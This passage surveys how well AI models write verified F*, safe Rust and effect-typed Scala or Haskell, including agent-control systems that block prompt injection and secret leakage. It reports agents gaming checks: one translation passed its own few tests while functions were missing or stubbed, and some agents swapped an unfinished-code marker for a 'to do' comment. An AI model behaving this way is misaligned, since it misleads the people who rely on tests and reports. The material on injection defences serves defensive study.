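- The final version guarantees that every reported distance equals the length of the shortest path, and that the program finishes within a stated number of steps.

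This took 46 commits and about a dozen rounds of comments from Swamy. Other algorithms needed more work. The project's catalogue, produced by an AI review, lists Kruskal's algorithm as proved to return a forest (a set of connections without loops), but the algorithm is supposed to find the forest with the lowest total weight that links everything. Swamy estimates that people still have about 5,000 lines of specification to review.

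The language's design also affected how easily agents could write proofs. In Low*, an older system for F* code that changes memory, whoever writes a proof has to reason about the whole memory at each step. A doctoral student needed many months to verify a doubly linked list in Low*, while agents quickly produced one in Pulse.

Agents have since written larger programs. *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server*, a chapter of F*'s online book, describes an implementation of the protocol that protects most web traffic. Agents running on GPT-5.5 produced the first verified version in about two weeks for roughly $3,000. It has more than 130,000 lines, from which F*'s tools generate about 45,000 lines of C. The client and server can both communicate with OpenSSL, the standard implementation.

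Ahman et al. recall that Microsoft Research began Project Everest in 2016 to build verified replacements for secure web software, including TLS. The project never completed the proof for the main part of the TLS connection procedure. But comparing the agents' work with Project Everest overstates what the agents achieved, because they reused its verified cryptography and implemented only one common configuration.

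The proofs show that the client and the server each follow a specification of several thousand lines, and that the two derive the same keys if they have exchanged the same messages. They do not show that those keys stay secret from an attacker. The program also relies on OpenSSL's unverified code to check certificates.

*Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by F*'s developers, describes a third project of similar size, a verified memory manager that can replace the one in OCaml 4.14.0. The paper concludes that automated proof has "largely become a reality" since late 2025, and that the main remaining difficulty is checking that the specifications match what people want.

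These projects are strong evidence that agents can write F*, since F* accepts the programs they wrote, but weak evidence of how reliably they do so. The developers chose the projects, guided the agents and, in the textbook project, let an agent pick the algorithms. None of the three accounts gives a success rate, and the controlled studies described above used models from 2024 or earlier. *Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) calls its own experience report anecdotal, but argues that the method is now practical for an expert who reviews the specifications and occasionally supplies an invariant.

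There is even less evidence from outside the F* team. _Experiment with F* formally verified components generated via Claude_ (Stringy, 2026) proposed replacing part of a C++ program with verified F* code that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped write. The component stores and looks up network addresses. F* accepted the proofs for searching and inserting, but unlike the C++ code, the replacement at first reported success even when it ignored a duplicate address. A later commit fixed this.

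### Errors that come with F*

Many of the models' errors were ordinary programming mistakes. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 failed most often on syntax, while GPT-4 and the trained small models most often used names that did not exist or were not available in the file. Giving Phi-2 the names of the lemmas used in the human solution reduced these naming errors by about a quarter. The 2026 agents could search the libraries themselves.

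Unstable solver proofs are harder to fix. Z3 searches for proofs using rules of thumb, so a small change elsewhere in a file can stop it from finding a proof it found before. Dafny and Verus have the same problem. Chakraborty and colleagues found that F* could re-check only 90% of the human-written definitions in isolation, and they name this sensitivity as one cause of the failures. They left the other 10% out of their tests, so their scores do not show how well models handle unstable proofs. An agent can add lemmas that break a proof into smaller steps, but Swamy does not report how often his agents had to do this or how many of their proofs later broke.

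F* also has commands that skip a proof, `admit` and `assume`, much like Lean's `sorry`. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* recommends using a setting that turns any use of them into an error, and checking that the agent ran F* with it.

Mistakes with effects are more specific to F*. A model might mark a function as `Tot` even though it changes memory or F* cannot prove that it terminates. Chakraborty and colleagues did not separately count these mistakes, which would fall under "semantic errors", along with wrong types and failed proofs.

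The best evidence on how agents handle them comes from proofs that programs terminate. When the textbook project began, a Pulse proof showed only that a program's answer would be right if the program finished. During the project, an F* developer added a way to prove that a loop ends by naming a quantity that shrinks on each iteration, as in Dafny. The feature was too new for the model to have seen it in training. After reading a few handwritten examples, the agents added these quantities to nearly all the loops in the library. One agent also found that the new check rejected some valid loops, worked around the problem, and wrote a minimal example that the developers used to fix it.

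## Can models write Rust that the borrow checker accepts?

Rust requires less of a model than F* does, because the model only has to write code that follows the compiler's rules about memory, without a specification or proof. Current models usually manage this in short programs. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote working Rust for 92% of the contest problems in VeriContest, with a single attempt at each. Larger programs are harder because many functions share the same data, and the code must be consistent about which of them may change it. Most of the evidence about larger programs comes from translating existing C code into Rust.

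### A rejected program and two repairs

The Rust compiler rejects this program:

```rust
fn main() {
    let mut names = vec![String::from("Ada"), String::from("Grace")];
    let first = &names[0];
    names.push(String::from("Barbara"));
    println!("{first}");
}
```

In Rust, every value has one owner, here the variable `names`, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. A shared reference (`&`) normally allows only reading, while an exclusive reference (`&mut`) also allows changes. At any point, a value may have several shared references or one exclusive reference, but never both. A reference's lifetime is the stretch of the program over which it must stay valid. The lifetime of `first` runs from the third line to the `println!`.

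The call to `push` needs an exclusive reference to the vector while `first` is still in use, so the compiler rejects the code with error E0502. The rule prevents a memory error called use after free. A vector keeps its elements in one block of memory, and when the block is full, `push` may move them to a larger block and release the old one, which would leave `first` pointing to released memory.

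One repair borrows the name after the change instead of before it:

```rust
    names.push(String::from("Barbara"));
    let first = &names[0];
    println!("{first}");
```

Another keeps the original order and copies the text:

```rust
    let first = names[0].clone();
```

Both versions print "Ada". The copy takes time and memory, which matters if the program does this for a million records. The copy also keeps the old text if the program later changes `names[0]`. If the program needed the current name, that is a bug the compiler will not report.

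The rules also have exceptions that a model has to learn. *A Calculus for Borrowability* (2026) explains one. In `v.push(v.len())`, the exclusive borrow for `push` begins before the program reads the length, so the ordinary rules would forbid the call. Rust accepts it by splitting the exclusive borrow into two phases.

### What acceptance guarantees

If the borrow checker accepts a program written only in safe Rust, the program cannot have use-after-free errors or data races. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory at once without coordination and at least one of them changes it. Safe Rust also prevents a program from reading or writing outside an array, partly through checks while the program runs.

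These guarantees remove a large class of security flaws. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, attributes roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows to memory errors in C and C++. In one of his examples, a C program copies a password into an eight-byte buffer, and a longer password can overwrite the neighbouring variable that records whether the login succeeded. Google's Gemini translated the program into safe Rust that compares the text directly, so there is no buffer to overflow.

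Acceptance leaves several things open:

- **Results.** The compiler does not know what the program is for.
- **Panics.** A panic is a deliberate stop when something goes wrong at run time, such as an index out of range. Wallach notes that a call to `unwrap`, which panics if an expected value is missing, led to an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025.
- **Arithmetic.** By default, an overflow causes a panic in a debug build but silently wraps around in a release build.
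- **`unsafe` blocks.** Inside them, code can use raw pointers, which the borrow checker does not track. A mistake there can corrupt memory that safe code uses.

The guarantee also depends on the compiler. *A Calculus for Borrowability* found 119 open and closed issues in the Rust compiler's public tracker that were labeled "unsound" and concerned areas related to borrowing and lifetimes. It excluded 92 of them, some because they involved experimental features or had nothing to do with borrow checking. The number of flaws that could affect ordinary code is therefore much smaller than 119, but not zero.

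### Repairing compiler errors in 2023

Models could fix many Rust errors before coding agents existed. In *Fixing Rust Compilation Errors using LLMs*, Deligiannis and Mehrotra (2023) built RustAssistant, a tool that runs the compiler and sends the model one error at a time. It includes about 50 lines of code on either side of each relevant location. The model returns a list of line changes, which the tool applies before compiling again and working on any new errors they caused. If it stops making progress, it restores the earlier code and moves to the next error.

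In one example, a function returned a reference to a value in a table protected by a lock. The function releases the lock when it returns, so the caller would have had the reference without holding the lock. GPT-4 changed the function to return an `Arc`, a pointer that lets several owners share a value. The compiler then reported that the table still had the old type, and GPT-4 corrected that too.

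The tool could request up to five candidate fixes at each step and keep the one that left the fewest errors:

| Fixed in 2023, five candidates per step | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 270 small programs, one per error code | 73.7% | 92.6% |
| 50 programs from Stack Overflow questions | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| 182 broken commits from popular Rust libraries | 35.7% | 73.6% |

Success rates on the small programs were similar for syntax, type, ownership and lifetime errors, so ownership errors were not unusually hard to fix in isolation.

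Fixes in the first two rows had to compile and pass a test. One small program shifted the number 7.0 left by 2, which Rust does not allow for floating-point numbers. Shifting left by 2 means multiplying by 4, but GPT-4 multiplied by 2 instead, and its fix compiled but failed the test. Fixes to the commits only had to compile. The researchers inspected the 134 repaired commits and found that 9 behaved differently from the developers' own version.

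### Translating C projects into safe Rust

Translating C into Rust is a harder test because C code often shares pointers in ways that safe Rust forbids. The model may have to redesign the data structures rather than correct one line.

Khatry, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CRUST-Bench*, collected 100 C projects with an average of 958 lines. For each one, they wrote the Rust types and function signatures by hand and adapted the project's tests. The model had to fill in the functions without using `unsafe`. Since there are 100 projects, each number in the table is also a percentage:

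| April 2025: projects that compile / pass all tests | One attempt | Three repairs from compiler errors | Three repairs from compiler errors and failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 32 / 15 | 69 / 28 | 54 / 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26 / 13 | 54 / 23 | 49 / 32 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 7 | 52 / 18 | 42 / 22 |

Of o1's first drafts for 100 projects, 68 failed to compile. Borrowing errors were the most common problem and appeared in 42 projects, while type mismatches appeared in 30. After repair, only 9 projects still had borrowing errors. When the feedback also included failed tests, more projects worked but fewer compiled, probably because the models made larger changes and introduced new errors.

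The figures for Claude 3.7 are harder to interpret. Only 18 of its first drafts had borrowing errors, but 44 had missing or unfinished functions, which might have had borrowing errors if the model had completed them. *SafeTrans* (2025), which tested six models on 2,653 C programs, also found that compilation errors were the most common failure when models translated without help.

A year later, a better procedure greatly improved results, even with an open model. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) used 24 of the CRUST-Bench projects, all but two of them longer than 1,000 lines. Its system orders the functions so that each one comes after those it calls, then gives them to an agent to translate one at a time. It runs the compiler after each function and sends any errors back for repair. At the end, other agents remove the remaining `unsafe` code and fix test failures.

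| April 2026, 24 projects | Compile | Pass all tests | Average share of lines that are `unsafe` |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust, a rule-based translator with no language model | 15 | 5 | 69.6% |
| CRUST-Bench's repair loop with Qwen3-Coder-480B | 11 | 6 | 0.68% |
| ORBIT with Qwen3-Coder-480B | 24 | 22 | 0.06% |

The last two rows use the same model and handwritten interfaces, so the improvement came from ORBIT's procedure and its larger budget. But the test is small, and Farrukh and colleagues selected the projects themselves.

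They also found that passing tests can hide missing work. When they asked the same agent to translate one project in a single prompt, the result compiled and passed every test the agent had included. But seven functions were missing, six were empty stubs, and the agent had written only 12 tests, while the C project had about 450 test cases. Some agents also replaced a marker for unfinished code with a "to do" comment, which satisfied the instruction to remove the marker. ORBIT therefore checks separately that each function has a real body.

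### Results under DARPA's TRACTOR programme

TRACTOR, a research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA, aims to translate C into Rust as good as a skilled developer would write. Six teams began work in June 2025. Their systems combine language models with program analysis to varying degrees, so their scores do not measure the models alone.

The first set of tests, Battery 01, has 150 small C programs. According to Farrukh and colleagues, the six teams passed 82.2% of it on average, ranging from 48.0% to 98.7%. Wallach, who manages the programme, said in 2026 that it was too early to name a winner.

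Farrukh and colleagues ran ORBIT, which was not one of the six systems, on 13 of the 15 programs that the teams failed most often. It passed 9. Ownership was often not the cause of the failures. In one case, the C program calculated a power with 64-bit precision and the Rust version used 32 bits. In another, the C function stopped printing at the first zero byte, while its closest Rust equivalent printed everything.

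By September 2026, the programme had added a second battery and three larger projects. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) explain in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* that the evaluators count a translation as correct if it gives the same outputs as the compiled C program on every test. Okhravi and colleagues stress that this does not prove the two programs equivalent.

### Accepted translations with wrong results

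Published translations often produce wrong results. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) surveyed 34 translation systems that use language models. Eleven had released both the original C and the translated Rust in runnable form. In November 2026 he ran both versions on generated inputs and compared every output, ignoring inputs for which the C standard does not define the program's behavior.

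All eleven systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, 93 of which caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check had never compared the original program and its translation on an input that would reveal the fault.

One C function calculates the hexagonal number n(2n − 1), but its Rust translation calculates n², so for n = 3 it returns 9 instead of 15. The system's records show that the translation passed both a fuzzer, which tries many inputs, and a model checker, which searches for counterexamples. But the model checker's setup ran the Rust version only on the number 12 and never reached the comparison with the C version. Another system's translation of the Unix command `tail` printed the last three lines of a file when the user asked for the last three bytes.

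These defects do not give an error rate for current models. Several of the systems date from 2024, and one, SACTOR, did not release the translations behind its main results. The count is also incomplete, because Hassnain's method caught between 20% and 91% of the bugs he planted to test it, depending on the system.

### Copying, run-time checks and unsafe blocks

A model can satisfy the borrow checker without solving the underlying ownership problem:

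| Change to the code | Does the memory guarantee survive? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganize who owns the data and when other code borrows it | Yes | More thought, and sometimes a new design |
| Copy the data with `clone` | Yes | Time and memory, and the copy can become outdated |
| Share the data through `RefCell` or `Mutex` | Yes | Checks at run time, and a conflict can stop or block the program |
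| Use raw pointers in an `unsafe` block | Only if the author made no mistake | Somebody has to review the code by other means |

`RefCell` moves the borrowing rules from compile time to run time. This version of the earlier program compiles:

```rust
let names = RefCell::new(vec![String::from("Ada"), String::from("Grace")]);
let list = names.borrow();
names.borrow_mut().push(String::from("Barbara"));
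println!("{}", list[0]);
```

The code panics on the third line because `list` is still borrowing the vector. Memory stays safe, but an error that the compiler would have caught now stops the program while it is running. `Mutex` does a similar job for data shared between threads, where the same mistake can leave the program waiting forever.

The `unsafe` version also compiles:

```rust
let first: *const String = &names[0];
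names.push(String::from("Barbara"));
println!("{}", unsafe { &*first });
```

This brings back the original fault. The program may print "Ada", print nonsense or crash, depending on what has happened to the released memory.

Models often resort to `unsafe` when the borrow checker rejects their code, according to *AdaTrans* (2026). But they rarely do so when the instructions forbid it. In CRUST-Bench, at most 1% of any model's translations used `unsafe` or an experimental Rust feature. A developer can also enforce the ban with a compiler setting. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes an Intel system that rejects `unsafe` code this way and then has the model try again. The setting covers only the code being compiled, so a library the program uses may still contain `unsafe` blocks.

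Some `unsafe` code is unavoidable if C programs will call the translated code, because a thin layer has to accept their raw pointers. That layer can undo the benefit of the translation. Okhravi and colleagues saw one team's system produce a safe Rust function together with an `unsafe` wrapper for C callers. The wrapper repeated the whole calculation and never called the safe function. A count of `unsafe` operations is not enough to judge whether each one was necessary, so the evaluators also describe them.

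Copies and run-time checks are less visible than `unsafe` code. Farrukh and colleagues measured `unsafe` lines and raw pointers, and Khatry and colleagues counted compiler errors, but neither study reports how often models used `clone` or `RefCell`. Their low `unsafe` figures therefore do not show how well the models handled ownership. Human reviewers in TRACTOR do assess ownership. They give the lowest mark, "fighting the borrow checker", to code that copies data everywhere and uses `RefCell` or `Mutex` at the first sign of sharing, but they do not penalize an occasional copy.

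*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) found that human translations did better than automated ones on the most important aspects of safety, though they too had problems with readability and documentation. No automated method was best on every measure.

### How Verus compares

Verus code has to pass the borrow checker and then a verifier. GPT-5.5 wrote working Rust for 92% of the VeriContest problems but completed only 14% of the Verus proofs.

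Models are trained on far less Verus than Rust, which helps explain the syntax errors described earlier. But training data cannot account for the whole gap, because the borrow checker applies the same rules to every program, whereas a Verus proof needs invariants specific to the program and its specification. The gap shrinks with newer models and feedback, as Claude Opus 5.5's Verus results showed.

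Verus takes extra work, but it can catch errors that the Rust compiler accepts. If the hexagonal-number function had a postcondition that the result equals n(2n − 1), Verus would reject the version that calculates n². It would also require proof that the overflows and panics described above cannot happen. For a translation from C, however, somebody first has to write the postcondition, and many old C projects have no specification except the code itself.

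## Can agents work in languages whose types track effects?

A Rust program can pass the borrow checker and still delete the user's files or send them to a stranger. Effect types like those in F* would reveal such actions, but writing F* also involves proofs. Scala and Haskell can track effects without proofs, and in 2026 researchers tested agents that act by writing programs in these languages. In most of the tests, the compilers rejected few programs, though the programs were short and the prompts described the functions the agents could call.

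### How Scala records which capabilities code holds

Scala 3 is a general-purpose language widely used in industry. Its experimental capture checking feature tracks the capabilities that code holds, such as an open file or permission to contact a particular website. A function "captures" the capabilities it can use, and its type lists them all.

Suppose `out` is a capability for a file, and a program defines two functions:

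```scala
val count = (text: String) => text.length
val save  = (text: String) => out.write(text)
```

The compiler works out their types without help:

- `count` has the type `String -> Int`. The plain arrow means that it captures nothing, so it is a pure function, which can only compute a result.
- `save` has the type `String ->{out} Unit`. The name in braces shows that it can use `out`, and `Unit` means that it returns no useful value.

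Where code requires a pure function, the compiler accepts `count` but not `save`. The type `String => Unit`, with a double arrow, accepts functions that capture anything.

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this feature to build TACIT, a system that controls what an agent can do. They work at EPFL, the Swiss university where Odersky created Scala, so they were testing their own technology. An agent connected to TACIT writes Scala code instead of calling tools directly. The code runs only after the compiler accepts it, and if the compiler rejects it, the agent revises it and tries again.

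TACIT also limits how long the agent's code holds a capability. A call to `requestFileSystem("/data")` opens one folder for a single block of code. If the agent tries to keep its access by returning a function that reads a file later, the compiler rejects the code because the function's type would have to refer to a capability that does not exist outside the block.

### Using a secret without revealing it

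TACIT puts the contents of confidential files in a container called `Classified`. In simplified form, it has one important method:

```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[B](op: T -> B): Classified[B]
```

The `map` method applies a function to the contents and puts the result in a new container. It has a plain arrow in its definition, so it accepts only pure functions. If `secret` is a `Classified[String]`, the compiler accepts the first of these lines and rejects the second:

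```scala
secret.map(text => text.length)
secret.map(text => out.write(text))
```

The first line produces a `Classified[Int]`, so even the length of the text stays in the container. For the second, the compiler reports an error of this form:

```
Found:    (text: String) ->{out} Unit
Required: String -> Unit
Note that capability `out` cannot flow into capture set {}.
```

The compiler rejects this code because the function tries to use `out`, so its type lists `out`, and `map` allows no capabilities. It would also reject a function that sent the text over the network or printed it, since both actions need a capability. These checks don't depend on inferring the agent's intent or detecting suspicious text.

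An agent can still do useful work with the secret without reading it. To summarize a confidential contract, it passes the container to a function called `chat`, which gives the text to a separate model that the user trusts. `chat` returns the summary in another container. When the agent prints it, the user sees the summary on a private channel, while the agent sees only `Classified(****)`.

Some features of ordinary Scala would defeat this scheme. An unchecked cast, for example, makes the compiler treat a value as if it had a different type. TACIT compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids unchecked casts and reflection, which lets a program look up and call code by name while it runs.

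### Results on customer service and bug fixing

Capture checking is experimental, so models can have seen very little code that uses it. To find out whether this held agents back, Odersky and colleagues gave three models the same tasks in two ways, with ordinary tool calls and with TACIT. The tasks came from τ²-bench, which simulates conversations with customers of an airline and an online shop. Each figure is an average over ten runs per task:

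| 2026 | Airline: tool calls → Scala | Retail: tool calls → Scala | Scala snippets needing a retry (airline, retail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% → 45.2% | 53.3% → 57.0% | 1.58%, 0.32% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% → 61.0% | 75.1% → 77.5% | 1.43%, 0.33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% → 58.6% | 74.6% → 75.5% | 7.93%, 1.57% |

All three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better when they wrote Scala. Between 0.32% and 7.93% of snippets needed a retry, and those that did averaged fewer than 1.4 retries.

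The researchers also tested MiniMax M2.5 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues from GitHub. It resolved 41.7% of them through TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools. The difference is five issues, which could easily be due to chance.

These results show that writing Scala did not make the agents noticeably worse at their tasks. They are weaker evidence that models can write capture-checked code in general, partly because the customer-service tasks made little use of capture checking. For instance, an agent cancelled a booking by calling `cancelReservation` with a booking number, and that method's published signature contains no capture annotations. The compiler also infers most capture sets, so a model could often write ordinary Scala. The common errors were ordinary too, such as forgetting that a value might be null or that a dollar sign inside a string can introduce a variable.

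In a separate, more demanding test with confidential files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a correct answer in 99.2% of 120 trials with the `Classified` container, and MiniMax M2.5 in 90.0%. Some rejected programs in the study did contain mistakes about capabilities. One declared a function that takes a `FileEntry`, which cannot hold capabilities, and then passed it a file that held one. The parameter type should have been `FileEntry^`, where the caret allows capabilities. These mistakes are easy to correct because the compiler names the capability responsible.

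The prompts also gave the models information they may have lacked. In the customer-service tests, the prompt listed the methods and data types the agent could use. In the test with confidential files, the prompt included a worked example, and the agent could look up the rest of the interface. The scores therefore do not show that models already know capture checking. This hardly matters for many practical uses, since a developer can provide the same information.

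A more important limitation is that the agents' Scala programs were short. A typical customer-service snippet looks up an order or changes a booking. Even in SWE-bench Lite, the agent repaired Python software and used Scala only to search files, edit them and run commands. People who understand capture checking have to write the reusable part of TACIT, about 1,000 lines that define the capabilities, and no model was tested on designing such a library.

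### Comparing Scala with a common language

The small gains in the customer-service tests may have come from letting the agent write programs, which can combine several requests with loops and conditions. A tool-calling agent issues separate requests and reads each result. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to structured results and the compiler's error messages. To measure any loss in performance from using Scala, they would have needed a comparison with an agent that wrote the same programs in a common language such as Python.

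Their closest comparison is with CaMeL, an earlier system that runs an agent's code in a restricted form of Python and tracks sensitive data while the program runs. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hostile text can divert an agent from its work. The researchers describe the two systems' scores as comparable, but with OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT did worse than CaMeL in all four groups of tasks. The largest gap was in office tasks, where TACIT completed 52.9% and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, each system did better in two groups. The systems differ so much in design that these scores are weak evidence about the languages themselves.

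A study of ordinary programming gives a cleaner comparison, though without capture checking. Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Perish or Flourish?*, gave GPT-5 the same 721 LeetCode problems in four languages. The model had one attempt at each, with its reasoning mode turned off:

| GPT-5, one attempt | Java | Scala | OCaml | Haskell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 4.62% | 9.27% | 13.73% | 24.28% |
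| Passed all tests | 61.14% | 58.36% | 52.16% | 42.34% |

GPT-5's Scala failed to compile twice as often as its Java, but passed the tests almost as often. Scala alone therefore seems to lower a model's success rate only slightly. Failures were rarer in TACIT's customer-service tests, probably because the snippets were simpler than a LeetCode solution and mostly called functions described in the prompt. It is still unknown how much capture checking would add to the failure rate on longer programs.

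### When the code has to fit into a larger program

The same EPFL group found much higher rejection rates with a more demanding design. In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a Scala program contain gaps that a model fills while the program runs. The surrounding code determines the type of value each gap must produce. The model can use any variable or function available at that point, and can leave smaller gaps for later calls to fill.

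The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Suppose a program stores a balance of 100 and asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a number. The model's code subtracts 50 but then returns text. LACUNA rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. In Python, the code would subtract 50 before the mistake caused an error.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that DeepSeek's V4 Flash wrote. About two-thirds of the questions needed no retry. On the retail tasks in τ²-bench, the compiler rejected 22.4%, and the model had to rewrite its code an average of 7.1 times per task. With TACIT, DeepSeek V3.2 needed a retry for 1.57% of its retail snippets. The models and settings differ, but LACUNA's design may also have contributed to the gap, because its code has to combine tool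 results with values from earlier turns and fit the type that the surrounding program expects.

The extra difficulty lowered the scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That 14-point gap is substantial, although Zhao, Xu and colleagues call the result "on par" with the tool-calling agent. Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with tool calls. The compiler rejected 3.2% of Flash-Lite's code on retail tasks and 89% on telecom tasks.

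The researchers suspect part of the problem is that models see less Scala than Python in training. Capture checking is an optional layer in LACUNA, so many of the rejections may have been ordinary type errors. Both models also ran with reasoning turned off, and stronger models with reasoning on might have done better.

### What the types prevented, and what they cannot prevent

In the test with confidential files, Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials per model in which something tried to make the agent reveal a secret. With the `Classified` container, neither model revealed anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. The trials alone do not prove perfect security. The argument from the types is stronger evidence because it applies to any program the compiler accepts, and the trials confirm that the implementation behaved as intended.

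That argument is limited because the types do not cover side channels, which reveal information through something other than a program's output. For example, code inside `map` could run longer when a secret has a certain property, and an observer could learn from the delay whether the secret has it.

The Scala compiler also cannot check what an external program does if the agent has permission to run one. TACIT lets the user list the commands the agent may run, and its developers recommend adding a sandbox, which restricts programs at the level of the operating system.

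The agent's code can also be no safer than the library it calls. For example, the `chat` function sends text to another model but counts as pure, so code inside `map` may call it. The compiler cannot confirm that the other model is trustworthy or that it does not keep the text. Library authors can also mark a module as safe even though it uses forbidden features, and the compiler accepts the label without checking it. A mistake in either place could expose a secret without causing any error in the agent's code. The compiler could be wrong too. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the core of capture checking, but they have not yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides its intended guarantees.

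Finally, an agent can do harm with a capability it legitimately holds. `cancelReservation` accepts any booking number, so a confused agent could cancel the wrong trip. On AgentDojo, attackers achieved their goal in 1 of 1,926 trials with TACIT and 8 of 1,898 with LACUNA. Misuse of legitimate capabilities may explain some of these failures, though TACIT's developers attribute their one failure to how the benchmark scores answers. Zhao, Xu and colleagues write that the protection is only as tight as the set of capabilities the developer grants.

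### Effect types in Haskell

Haskell has tracked effects in its types for decades, so models have seen far more of this kind of code in Haskell. An ordinary Haskell function is pure. Code that reads files or uses the network has an `IO` type, and the compiler rejects it where a pure value is expected.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, built an agent system called ELBA on this feature. One of their examples is an agent that compiles a bibliography using only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. An agent with unrestricted file access could invent a reference and write it to the file. ELBA instead requires the agent's program to have the type `BibIO ()`, which allows only three actions with outside effects:

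1. `dblpSearch` searches DBLP and returns the identifiers of matching papers.
2. `dblpFetchBib` downloads an entry and returns it as a `Trusted Bib`. The agent cannot create a value of this type in any other way.
3. `appendToBibFile` adds an entry to the bibliography, but only if it is a `Trusted Bib`.

The agent can freely sort and filter the entries, since this needs no effects. If it calls Haskell's usual `writeFile`, the compiler rejects the program because `writeFile` returns an `IO` action where `BibIO` is required. In 100 bibliography tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, ELBA produced no false citations among 925, while an ordinary agent with web search produced 19 among 1,002. The types guarantee only where an entry came from, so the agent could still choose an irrelevant paper.

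The models had little trouble writing the code. Across 2,688 runs on AgentDojo, they needed an average of 0.13 retries per run, and only seven runs ended because the model could not produce an acceptable program. GPT-5 did worse on the LeetCode problems, where its Haskell failed to compile on almost a quarter of them, but the ELBA models were newer and their programs were usually short combinations of functions from a list in the prompt.

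Zhou and colleagues also compared ELBA with CaMeL on the same 21 workplace messaging tasks, using the same four models for both. They ran each system with and without its rules about where information may go:

| Tasks completed out of 21 | ELBA, no rules | CaMeL, no rules | ELBA, with rules | CaMeL, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 6 |
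| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 13 | 8 | 4 |

Without the rules, the models completed 64 of 84 tasks by writing Haskell and 61 by writing CaMeL's restricted Python. This is the closest available comparison between an effect-typed language and a common one on agent tasks, and it suggests that Haskell did not hold the models back. However, the two systems also organize the agent's work differently, so the comparison does not isolate the influence of the language.

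With the rules, ELBA's total fell from 64 to 37. The rules, rather than the difficulty of writing Haskell, caused most of this loss. The rules come from an existing library called LIO, which labels each piece of data with its source and sensitivity. The types force the agent's program to go through LIO, but LIO checks the labels while the program runs. If an agent reads an untrusted web page and then tries to message the user, LIO can stop the program even though the compiler accepted it.

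In a worst-case test that assumed an attacker controlled part of the agent, the rules stopped all 2,940 attempted attacks. That result reflects the researchers' review of 29 attempts that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. Without the rules, 894 attempts succeeded. The main drawback is that the rules also block some of the agents' work: agents completed 44% of their tasks with the rules and 73% without them.

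### A language designed for agents

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, created a new language in which agents, tools and permissions are part of the syntax. The type of a function that applies a change to a software project looks like this:

```
flow apply(p: Patch) -> unit ![Approval.request, Repo.apply]
```

The list after the exclamation mark contains every effect the function may pass to its caller, here asking a person for approval and changing the project. ETAS can also restrict the order of effects. The rule `Approval.request >> Repo.apply` means that a request for approval must come before any request to change the project. Scala's capture sets cannot express this, because they record which capabilities a function can use, not the order in which it uses them.

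ETAS also records requests that never reach the outside world. In a dry run, a developer can replace the real change to the project with a harmless substitute. In many effect systems, this substitution would remove the effect from the type, so a function that skipped the approval step would look fine during testing. ETAS still records the request, so it rejects the function.

Most of the evaluation concerns the compiler rather than the models. The compiler accepted two correct programs and rejected four that the researchers had altered to break a rule. The best evidence about models comes from an experiment in which agents revised their own ETAS code. After five revisions, an agent that answers questions about financial documents had improved from 69.9% to 78.9% on 256 questions, and its code had grown from 8 lines to 58. An agent for patent questions improved from 30% to 72% on 50 questions.

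ETAS is so new that models can have seen almost none of it in training. These revisions therefore show that models can write at least small programs in an unfamiliar effect-typed language. But Tan and colleagues do not report how many revisions the compiler rejected, so the experiment provides little evidence about reliability.

### Koka, Effekt and Unison

Several older research languages make more use of effect types than Scala or Haskell. *A monadic interpreter and type-and-effect checker* (2026) describes Koka as a functional language that handles exceptions, iterators and asynchronous code with a single effect mechanism, and Effekt as a Scala library that passes effects as capabilities. Unison, another functional language, lists a function's effects, called abilities, in its type.

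No published work appears to measure how well models write any of the three languages. Recent papers on these languages are about their type theory. The Scala and Haskell results are a poor substitute, because both languages have large libraries and many years of public code, and Koka has far less of either.

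## Does scarce training data still hold models back?

Language models learn a programming language mainly from published code, and there is little of it in most of the languages this field uses. Koka, Effekt and Unison are extreme cases. Scarcity no longer seems to be the main obstacle for the best models of late 2026. Small open models still improve a great deal with extra training data, and checkers make it possible to produce that data automatically.

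### How much verified code people have published

Verus has the least public code of the main verification languages. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reported fewer than 500 Verus files on GitHub. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) reported fewer than ten public Verus repositories, compared with millions of examples of ordinary Rust.

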